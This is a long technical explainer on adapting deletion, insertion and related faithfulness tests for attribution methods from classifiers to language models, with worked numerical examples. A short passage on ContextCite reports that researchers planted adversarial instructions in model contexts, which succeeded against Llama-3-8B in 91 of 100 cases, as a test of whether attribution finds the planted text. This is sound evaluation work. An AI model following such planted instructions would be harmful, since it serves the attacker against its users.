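# Adapting deletion, insertion and other faithfulness tests from classifiers to models that generate sequences

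## How do deletion, insertion and retraining tests work on a classifier?

Faithfulness tests check explanations of machine-learning models. Many explanation methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. To test these scores, a researcher removes the highest-scoring parts, or keeps only those parts, and measures how much the output changes. The best-known tests date from 2015 to 2019 and were designed for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes and give each class a probability. Language models, molecule generators and software agents build their outputs step by step, so the tests must be adapted for them. Anyone adapting a test has to decide whether to recompute the probability of the original output or let the model produce a new one, and how to measure the difference.

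### Attribution and faithfulness

Suppose a small classifier reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. It returns 0.95 for "a warm and funny film" and 0.50 for an empty review (these figures are made up). An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One method might assign 0.22 to "funny", 0.18 to "warm", 0.03 to "film", 0.02 to "and" and 0 to "a". These scores add up to 0.45, the difference between 0.95 and 0.50. Most attribution methods try to divide this difference among the parts of the input.

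A different attribution method would probably give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. No one can settle such disagreements by checking the explanations against known correct answers, because people use attribution methods when they don't already know which inputs matter to a model.

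Human judgement does not settle them either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Most readers would find it natural for "funny" to come first, which makes that ranking plausible but not necessarily faithful. The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a definition closer to experiment, in which the scores should predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and deleting a word is one of the simplest interventions.

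### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, the tester removes the words one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and reruns the classifier after each removal.

| Words removed | Input left | Probability of "positive" | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a warm and funny film | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 1 | a warm and film | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | a and film | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | a and | 0.52 | 0.43 |
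| 4 | a | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The curve plots the probability against the fraction of words removed. Each step is one fifth wide, so the area under the curve, by the trapezoid rule, is

(0.95/2 + 0.85 + 0.55 + 0.52 + 0.50 + 0.50/2) / 5 = 0.629.

A smaller area is better, because it means the probability fell early. If the attribution had ranked the words in the opposite order, the removals would have left "warm and funny film", "warm funny film", "warm funny", "funny" and finally nothing, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.82 and 0.50. The area would have been 0.871, so the original ranking scores much better.

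In the table, "funny" has the highest score, yet removing it lowers the classifier's output by only 0.10, while removing "warm" afterwards lowers it by 0.30. Either word alone is enough to sustain most of the prediction, so the large drop comes only when both are gone. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat maps over an input rest on the assumption that its parts contribute independently, and here they do not. The curve can still be used to tell a good ranking from a bad one, but a single step in it can't be read as the contribution of a single word.

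In an insertion test, the tester starts from an empty input and adds words from the highest score down, and this time a larger area under the curve is better. Adding "funny" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.82, adding "warm" raises it to 0.92, and the area is 0.871. Deleting words from the lowest score up gives the same area, because it produces the same inputs in reverse order. The catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats the two procedures as equivalent.

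Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the deletion and insertion metrics in this form for image classifiers. The equivalence does not hold exactly in their version, because they delete pixels by setting them to zero but begin insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They use the blur because the first pixels to appear on a blank canvas can form a misleading shape, for example an oval that the classifier may classify as a balloon. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, their explanation method, also called RISE, reached a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 with the classifier ResNet50. Grad-CAM, an established method that needs access to the classifier's internals, reached 0.123 and 0.677. The gap on deletion is small in absolute terms, but the results for RISE varied by only about 0.0005 over three runs.

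The starting point also affects which kind of explanation scores well. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also notes that insertion tends to reward explanations that spread importance widely.

### The area over the perturbation curve

Three years before RISE, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had measured the same fall from the other side. They averaged the drops instead of the probabilities that remain, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

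AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], for k = 0, 1, …, L.

Here f is the classifier's score for the class in question, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after removing the k most relevant parts, and L is the number of removals. Samek and colleagues then average over all images in a data set. A larger value is better. For the film review, the drops in the table sum to 1.83, and dividing by six gives 0.305. The reverse ranking gives 0.103.

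In the original experiments, the researchers removed part of an image by overwriting a square of nine by nine pixels with random values. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image, and repeated the procedure ten times to even out the randomness. They also removed squares in random order for comparison, because almost any damage to an image lowers the score somewhat. An attribution passes the test only if removing squares in the order it gives lowers the score more than removing them in random order. On one of three data sets, heat maps built from the classifier's partial derivatives did worse than random order. The images in that set came from a different collection than the classifier's training images.

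### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A full curve takes one run of the model per step. For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets, defined two scores that each need only one altered input. Let m(x) be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out as important:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

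sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

The expression x \ r stands for the input without the words in r. High comprehensiveness means that removing these words greatly lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. Sufficiency is low when the words alone preserve most of that confidence, so a good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name. If r contains "funny" and "warm", comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. Either score is negative if the model is more confident on the reduced input than on the full one.

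Both scores depend on how many words r contains, so DeYoung and colleagues also average them over several sizes of r, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and keep the name AOPC for the averages. On film reviews, they compared attention weights, which are internal weights that a model places on its input words, with the scores of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Attention weights were more plausible, in that they agreed better with the evidence that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, on a scale from 0 to 1). But they were less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, on which LIME reached 0.187, attention 0.129 and a random ranking 0.058.

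### The retraining test

A review with its adjectives deleted is unlike the reviews the classifier was trained on, so the drop in probability may occur because the input is unusual rather than because information was lost. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, consider this the main drawback of the usual tests.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, responded with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, then replace a given share of each image's pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour. Next, they train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The new model has learned that the filler colour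 carries no information, so a fall in accuracy should come from the information that was removed. A larger fall indicates a better attribution. Because training runs vary, they trained five models for every setting.

Their control experiment gives a strong reason to retrain. They removed 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images at random. The original classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% on clean images to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on the damaged images still reached 63.5%. Most of the original classifier's drop must therefore have come from the unfamiliar look of the damaged images. With retraining, the basic attribution methods they tried did no better than choosing pixels at random.

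The retraining test grades an attribution method over a whole data set and cannot check the explanation of a single prediction. The retrained model is also not the model that the attribution explained, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored. If every review loses its top word, for example, a new classifier can learn to rely on "warm" where the old one relied on "funny". Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a piece of information is removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal. Later work, such as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), found that the test also favours blurry attributions.

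### What the tests take for granted

These tests are still standard. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) includes the areas under the deletion and insertion curves among its metrics, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists these curves, AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency as common ways to assess attributions. They all rely on properties of classifiers that researchers rarely need to mention.

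These tests require a single number to represent the model's output. Sarpong and Commey write the model as a function from an input to one real number, and when there are several classes, they use the score of one. The number doesn't have to be a class probability. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses the similarity between an object detector's original detection and its output on the damaged image, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the curves to models that predict a quantity.

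The tests also assume a deterministic output. The film classifier returns 0.95 for the same review every time, so any change in that score after a deletion is due to the deletion. They assume a fixed set of possible outputs, so "positive" is an option for "a and film" just as it is for the full review. Finally, they assume that the model produces its output in one forward pass, a single run of the computation from input to output, and that none of the output is fed back in as input.

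### Models that generate in steps

A sequential generator builds its output in a series of sampled steps, each depending on the steps before it. The most familiar kind is the language model, whose steps are tokens (words or pieces of words). The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a procedure called the decoder selects one, and the program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The steps generated so far form the prefix.

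In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-service agent has four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking for clarification 0.142 and denying the request 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the agent looks up the order. Sampled decoding draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the agent escalates the case about one time in five. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

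Stopping is also a step, in which the decoder completes the output by selecting the end-of-sequence token from the vocabulary. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) proves that each step is equivalent to first deciding whether to stop, with the probability of that token, and then choosing what to write if the output continues.

The probability of a whole output y = (y₁, …, y_T) for an input x is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

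p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, T.

Suppose a model reads the film review and writes the verdict "worth seeing". It gives "worth" a probability of 0.6, "seeing" 0.7 after "worth", and the end-of-sequence token 0.8 after "worth seeing". The probability of the complete verdict is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. The factorisation in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) also ends with a factor for the end-of-sequence token.

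Each of these features undoes something on which the classifier tests depend:

- The factorisation breaks the assumption of a single score, because every step has a probability of its own and there is more than one way to combine them.
- Sampling breaks the assumption of a deterministic output, because two runs on the same input can differ when nobody has changed anything.
- The stop decision breaks the assumption of a fixed set of outputs, because the length is now random and the candidates multiply with every step (a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count).
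- The prefix breaks the assumption of one forward pass, because each generated token is both an output and an input, as Nguyen (2026) stresses in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, and a word deleted from the prompt can therefore affect a late token either directly or through the earlier tokens that changed.

Greedy decoding is only a partial fix because it removes only the randomness, and in practice it doesn't always do that. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats. Depending on the model and the task, between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different outputs, and one changed token was often enough to make the rest of the text diverge.

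Petsiuk and colleagues faced a small version of the problem in 2018, when they applied RISE to an image-captioning model. They held the words written so far fixed and scored only the next word, which turns each step into a classification. This is a sound way to explain one word, but it doesn't provide a score for the whole caption.

Let x be the original input and x′ the perturbed input, which has been deliberately changed, for example by a deletion. A trajectory y is the full series of steps in one run of a generator. P and Q are the distributions over trajectories for x and x′. With plain sampling at a temperature of 1, P(y) = p(y | x) and Q(y) = p(y | x′). With greedy decoding, P assigns probability 1 to a single trajectory.

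The film classifier's output is a single step, so P and Q are each a pair of numbers. P is 0.95 and 0.05, from before removing "funny", and Q is 0.85 and 0.15, from after. The deletion test compares the first number in each pair. A generator's P and Q cover too many trajectories to write out, but a tester can draw samples from both distributions or, if the model's probabilities are available, compute the probability of a particular trajectory under each.

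## What is being explained when the output is a sequence?

The film classifier makes one prediction per review, so an attribution explains that prediction. A language model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir" makes a prediction for every word it generates (treating each French word as one token). Someone who asks why it produced this translation might want an explanation of the word "noir" or of the whole sentence. It is also unclear whether "Le chien est" counts as input, since the model generated these words but also uses them to predict "noir".

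Nguyen argues that many disagreements between attribution methods for language models come from choices like these, which researchers often leave unstated. The remedy proposed in May 2026 is an Attribution Contract, a statement of five things that should accompany every attribution:

- The score is the number that the attribution divides among the features, for example the log-probability of a token.
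- The conditioning is whatever the researcher holds fixed. A fixed prefix stays in the input and still affects the prediction, but the researcher doesn't perturb it or give it a share of the score.
- The target is the output under explanation, such as one token, a span of text or a whole response.
- The generative process is the way the model builds its output, for example from left to right.
- The eligible features are the parts of the input that can receive a share of the score.

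All five choices have an obvious default for a classifier. The score belongs to one class, nothing is held fixed, and every part of the input is eligible. The evaluator has to decide each of them for a generator. Even the size of a feature can vary. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) lets a feature be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, and treats attribution to the supplied context and attribution to the model's own earlier reasoning as separate tasks.

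### One translation under three contracts

Nguyen applies three contracts to the French translation. They all assume left-to-right generation.

| Contract | Target | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
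| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | log-probability of the sentence | "Le chien est noir" | prompt |

The attribution method is the same each time. Integrated Gradients, a standard method from 2017, moves in small steps from an uninformative baseline input b to the real input x and adds up how strongly the score S responds to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

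The attributions add up to S(x) − S(b), a property known as completeness. Most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" under the local contract and to "black" under the prompt-conditioned contract.

A deletion test with invented numbers shows why. The table gives the probability of each French word after a removal and the resulting drops in log-probability. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out the end-of-sequence token.

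| Removed | "Le" | "chien" | "est" | "noir" | Drop for "noir" | Drop for the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "black" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 3.01 |
| "dog" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| "Le chien est" | – | – | – | 0.02 | 3.81 | – |

If we explain the prediction of "noir" and treat the prefix as part of the input, the prefix matters most, because without it the model is at the start of a sentence, where "noir" is unlikely. If we hold the prefix fixed, "black" matters most. If we explain the whole output sentence, "dog" matters most, because removing it makes "chien" very improbable. All three answers are correct, so a researcher who reports only "the most important words" leaves readers unable to tell which of the three was measured.

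The prompt-conditioned and local attributions divide different totals, so dropping the prefix scores from the local attribution does not produce the prompt-conditioned one. For the local attribution, Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline in which both the prompt and the prefix are blank. For the prompt-conditioned attribution, the prefix is fixed and only the prompt starts blank, so the total is what the prompt adds when the model already has the prefix "Le chien est".

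The span-level score is a sum because a sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also takes the whole response as its target. It scores a prompt token by the log ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to the response's probability when that token could be any token in the vocabulary.

Diffusion language models fill in masked text over a series of steps, so the target of an explanation can also be the unfinished text at one step. In Nguyen's example, a masked position after "The capital of France is" first becomes "city" and later "Paris", and a researcher may want to explain "city". Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, have since built a method that estimates how much each word of the prompt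 contributes to the model's commitment to its text at each step.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

Two researchers can agree on the target and still differ on the score. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every candidate token a raw number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A token's probability therefore depends on its competitors' logits as well as its own. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out what this means for attribution to an input feature x. In terms of log-probability, their result is

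∂ log p_c / ∂x = ∂z_c / ∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ / ∂x

∂p_c / ∂x = p_c × ∂ log p_c / ∂x

An attribution of the logit uses only ∂z_c/∂x, so it ignores the logits of the other candidates. Suppose the only candidates are "noir", with a logit of 4, and "blanc", with a logit of 2, which gives "noir" a probability of 0.88. Removing one word from the prompt lowers both logits by 3, and the probability stays at 0.88. Removing a different word lowers only the logit of "noir", by 1, and the probability falls to 0.73. Measured by the logit of "noir", the first word is three times as important as the second, even though removing it leaves the probability unchanged.

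*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a real image classifier altered by adding the same term to every logit. The term depends on one corner of an internal layer. The alteration did not change the classifier's probabilities or the heat maps computed from them, but it badly distorted heat maps computed from the logits.

Probability and log-probability are more closely related. At any input, their gradients differ only by the factor p_c, so they rank the features identically. Integrated Gradients, however, collects gradients along a path on which p_c changes, so the two scores weight parts of the path differently and can produce different rankings. Lerma and Lucas found in an image example that switching from probability to log-probability made almost no visible difference for two methods that use a single gradient, but visibly changed the result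 of a method that follows a path. They generally recommend probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish when a probability is close to 1.

Log-probability is practical for sequences because token scores add up to the score of the span. Its drawback is that it gives too much weight to unlikely tokens. A fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the log-probability by 0.69, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers it by only 0.12. Raw probability instead gives too little weight to unlikely tokens. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

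The choice of score can change which words look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on GPT-2 XL that replaced internal activations instead of input words. The last token of a sentence's subject stood out much more when importance was measured by probability than by the difference between two logits. The score also doesn't have to concern a particular token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) offers one gradient method with three scores: the logit of a chosen token, the whole distribution over next tokens, and the model's confidence.

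### How much the contract changes the result

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model. The model answered 120 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. It used greedy decoding and at most 16 tokens per answer. When the prefix (the model's own earlier tokens) was eligible for attribution, it received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. The rest went to other input tokens.

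Changing only the score or the conditioning gave attributions whose rank correlation with the original ones was between 0.47 and 0.63 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). That is a large effect for a setting that papers often do not report. Such a change can reorder the features almost as much as a change of method did in the comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

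### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a document and mentions a person who does not appear in it. A developer runs Integrated Gradients on the person's name, finds that most of the attribution goes to the preceding words of the summary (the prefix) and very little to the document, and concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. The developer has treated attribution to the prefix as an answer to a question about the prompt, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

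The attribution may be accurate, since it was local and the preceding words of a text usually help to predict the next. Those words can also be useful evidence of an error. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, splits each token's probability among seven sources, including the text generated so far. But the developer wanted to know which parts of the document led to the name. For that, Nguyen recommends allowing attribution only to the document, holding the summary fixed up to the name, and scoring the name's log-probability.

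This is a better question, but it still leaves out part of the document's influence. In the translation, "noir" is masculine because "chien" is masculine, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". With the prefix fixed, "chien" stays even if "dog" changes, so the attribution for "noir" misses this influence. A developer who follows the recommendation could again find little attribution to the document and wrongly rule it out as a cause.

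*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in detecting unsupported tokens in answers written from retrieved documents. It runs a model on the same answer with and without the documents and compares the model's internal representation of each token. If an answer states a fact from the documents early on and then reasons from it, the representations of later tokens may barely change when the documents are removed, because the fact is still in the answer. Those tokens can look unsupported even though they are not. *CORTEX* therefore also takes into account how much the documents affected the earlier tokens that each token attends to.

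Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the indirect influence explicitly. The usual procedure, they observe, attributes each generated token to everything before it, sets the shares of generated tokens to zero and adds up what is left. Their method, CAGE, passes those shares back to the prompt instead. If "noir" owes 0.4 to "black" and 0.6 to "chien", and "chien" owes everything to "dog", the usual procedure credits "black" with 0.4 and "dog" with nothing, while CAGE credits "dog" with 0.6. Collecting all direct shares in a matrix A, they obtain the total influence as

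Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, A holds the direct influence, A² the influence through one intermediate token, and so on. On four models and three data sets that require several steps of reasoning, CAGE improved scores for attribution quality by up to 40% on average. It does so by assuming that influence is never negative and that it multiplies along a chain, neither of which is true of the network itself.

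Nguyen thinks CAGE and methods such as ContextCite, which attributes a response to parts of its context, answer different questions from tools that explain one token at a time. This is only partly convincing for CAGE, because Walker and Ewetz and the researchers they criticise all want to explain an output by its prompt, and a procedure that leaves out the prompt's influence through "chien" does so incompletely.

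### Matching the test to the contract

If attributions explain different things, no single deletion test can evaluate them all. Nguyen's rule is that a test must perturb only the eligible features and measure the score named in the contract. For a local attribution of "noir", the tester may delete words from the prompt and the prefix. For a prompt-conditioned attribution, the tester must leave the French words in place. For a span-level attribution, the tester deletes words from the prompt and recomputes the probability of the original French sentence, because letting the model write a new translation would test a different contract.

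In the invented figures, removing "dog" lowers the sentence's score by 4.32 and removing "black" lowers it by 3.01, so a span-level attribution that ranks "dog" above "black" is right. A tester who read only the score of "noir" would see a drop of 0.06 for "dog" and 2.89 for "black", and would wrongly mark the attribution as unfaithful.

In the OLMoE experiments, the Integrated Gradients order beat random orders on 91% of targets in the deletion test and on 78% in the insertion test. These results had little relation to the completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the computed attributions and the change in score they should equal. This can happen because deletion and insertion use only the order of the features, so doubling every attribution doubles the sum but leaves both curves unchanged. A good deletion curve is therefore evidence that "black" matters more than "dog", but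 little evidence that "black" accounts for 60% of the score.

### Longer outputs and the choice of contract

These experiments used one attribution method on one small model, so the correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 may not carry over to other methods or models. The short answers are a more serious limitation, because the prefix plays a larger role as the output gets longer. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measured the relative contributions of the source sentence and the translation so far to each prediction of an English–French translation model. The source's share fell as the translation went on, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sequence token.

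*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) found a similar pattern when it traced the predictions of the language model Qwen3-4B back to internal features at the prompt and at the generated text. The prompt dominated at first, the two were about equal near the 25th token, and by the 30th the generated text accounted for roughly 55% of the attribution. Nguyen's answers stopped at 16 tokens, so the 29% that went to the generated prefix probably understates its share in responses of ordinary length, where the self-attribution fallacy should be easier to commit.

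The Attribution Contract also gives no guidance on which contract to choose. Someone studying how a model keeps its grammar consistent will want the prefix to be eligible, while someone looking for the sentence in a document that led to an error will want to exclude it. None of the three left-to-right contracts can show a user what the model would have written without that sentence, because they all keep the generated words fixed when the prompt changes.

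## How is the original output re-scored under a perturbed input?

To re-score an output, the tester has the model generate it once from the original input, then computes the probability of that same output under each perturbed input. This probability provides the single number that deletion tests need. However, it also falls when the perturbation only changes the model's wording, and it can understate how much a deletion affects the later parts of an output.

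### One answer under several inputs

Suppose a language model reads three sentences of context: "The bridge opened in 1931", "It replaced a ferry" and "It is 310 metres long". A user asks when the bridge opened and how old it was in 2001. The model answers, "The bridge opened in 1931. It was 70 years old in 2001." To measure how much this answer depends on the opening date in the context, the tester takes four steps:

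1. Generate the answer from the full input and store its tokens.
2. Delete the sentence with the opening date from the context.
3. Append the stored answer to the shortened input and run the model once over the combined text.
4. Read off the log-probability of each stored answer token, given everything before it, and add these up.

A single run is enough because a language model computes a next-token distribution at every position of the text it reads. During generation it needs one run per token only because the later tokens do not exist yet. Researchers call this procedure teacher forcing, since the program supplies the stored token at each step even where the model would now choose another. The score of the stored output y under the perturbed input x′ is

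S(x′) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the effect of the perturbation is the drop S(x) − S(x′). With plain sampling at a temperature of 1, this equals log P(y) − log Q(y), so re-scoring compares the two distributions at one trajectory and ignores all the others.

The table gives invented probabilities for the bridge example.

| Deleted from the context | First sentence of the answer | Second sentence, given the first | Whole answer | Drop in log-probability |
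|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0 |
| opening date | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 3.71 |
| ferry | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.702 | 0.03 |
| length | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.712 | 0.01 |

Re-scoring adds no sampling noise because it does not sample a second output. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, uses teacher forcing for this reason. It re-scores a known correct answer, so the fixed text does not have to be the model's own. Re-scoring also keeps the length fixed, so both scores add up over the same tokens. It takes little compute, since a 200-token answer takes 200 successive runs of the model to generate but only one to re-score.

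*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that log-probabilities can differ slightly between runs on the same graphics processor, because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Its experiments use deterministic settings to prevent this. If the model samples, the original output also depends partly on chance. In the experiments with sampled decoding, the researchers generated 500 responses to each prompt and re-scored the most frequent one. Re-scoring requires access to the model's log-probabilities, which are easy to obtain from a model running locally but often not from a commercial service.

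### ContextCite's two metrics

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a much-used evaluation on this procedure. They divide a context C into sources, usually sentences, and ask which sources led the model to produce a response R to a query Q. Their top-k log-probability drop is

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the k highest-scoring sources, Q)

This is comprehensiveness computed with the log-probability of a response instead of a class probability. In the bridge example, the top-1 drop is 3.71 for an attribution that ranks the opening date first and 0.03 for one that ranks the ferry first.

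The other metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all the attribution scores together. The tester draws m random subsets of the sources, written as vectors v₁, …, v_m with a 1 for each source kept and a 0 for each source removed. For each subset, f(v) is the re-scored probability of R, and the attribution's prediction is the sum of the scores τ of the sources kept:

LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(v_m)], [τ·v₁, …, τ·v_m] )

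where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists. Unlike a deletion curve, the LDS depends on the relative sizes of the scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 predict that removing the first source does more damage than removing the other two together, while scores of 5, 4 and 3 predict the opposite, although both rank the sources in the same order.

ContextCite, the attribution method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates scores from the same kind of data. It removes each source with probability one half, re-scores the response, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response, log(p/(1 − p)), from the sources present. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attributions. Few rounds of deletion are needed because most statements depend on only a handful of sources. In one example,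 32 rounds were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The researchers estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every sentence of the response.

ContextCite was tested with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). Each sentence of a response was scored separately, with k set to 1, 3 and 5, and the results were averaged. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite consistently matched or beat attributions from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and the removal of one source at a time. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

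Planting instructions in the context creates a test with a known right answer. The researchers inserted adversarial text into the context of 100 test cases, and the attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of those 91.

### Do the metrics favour methods that resemble them?

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, retested ContextCite on the same data sets. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite reached an LDS of 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.87 on HotpotQA and 0.94 on CNN DailyMail. AttriBoT, which approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, reached 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85.

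On Qwen 3 8B, which method scored better depended on the metric. AttriBoT's top-1 drop was between 1.6 and 2 times as large as ContextCite's on all three data sets, while ContextCite had the higher LDS on all three. Trinh and colleagues expected this, because AttriBoT removes single sources, which is nearly what the top-1 drop measures, and ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions like those in the LDS. This similarity between method and metric is acceptable if the aim is to predict how deletions change the probability of a response, but it makes a high score weak evidence for anything beyond that.

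Trinh and colleagues prefer to measure whether the model still answers correctly. A third method, TracLLM, did best on that measure in seven of nine settings, although its LDS was lower than ContextCite's on every model and data set in the retest. The change of metric may not explain the whole reversal, because the accuracy test also used different material, multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

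They also found that attributions changed considerably after they trained a model on some of the passages in its context. Methods that use the response's log-probability then tended to give lower scores, which the researchers call unfaithful. That conclusion depends on what the attribution is for. If a model can produce an answer without a passage, a low score accurately measures its reliance on that passage, even though the passage supports the answer and a reader might want it as a citation.

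### Deletion curves for whole responses

Later work has kept the response fixed while changing the attribution method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses both ContextCite metrics to test a method that learns how well each of the model's separate sets of attention weights, called attention heads, predicts the effect of deletions. Training is done once and takes about 64,000 runs of the model. The method can then attribute a new response in less than half the time of a single run. Its scores were comparable to those of linear models fitted separately to each response using many deletions.

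Walker and Ewetz used deletion curves in December 2025 to test CAGE. They replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and recomputed the probability of the original output after each replacement. They compared CAGE with the usual procedure, which discards the credit given to generated text, on 500 examples each from MorehopQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and Facts, which asks the model to repeat some of the facts in a list. CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons, which covered five attribution methods, two models, the two data sets and two ways of scoring the curve, by an average of 11%. It also scored better in all 40 comparisons on a set of mathematics problems, by an average of 16%.

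Some of these wins are tiny. In one comparison on Facts, the area under the curve fell only from 0.185 to 0.184, and the standard deviation across examples was 0.10. In a comparison on MorehopQA, the area fell more, from 0.305 to 0.230. The comparisons also share prompts and models, so the 40 results are not independent. Their consistent direction is still good evidence that CAGE finds prompt sentences the usual procedure undervalues.

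The method is still used for newer models. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in a fixed response's log-probability among the masked tokens, giving positive scores to tokens that support the response and negative scores to those that oppose it. In tests on an attention-based model, its method had the best deletion scores on most retrieval and reasoning tasks.

### Averaging over replacements

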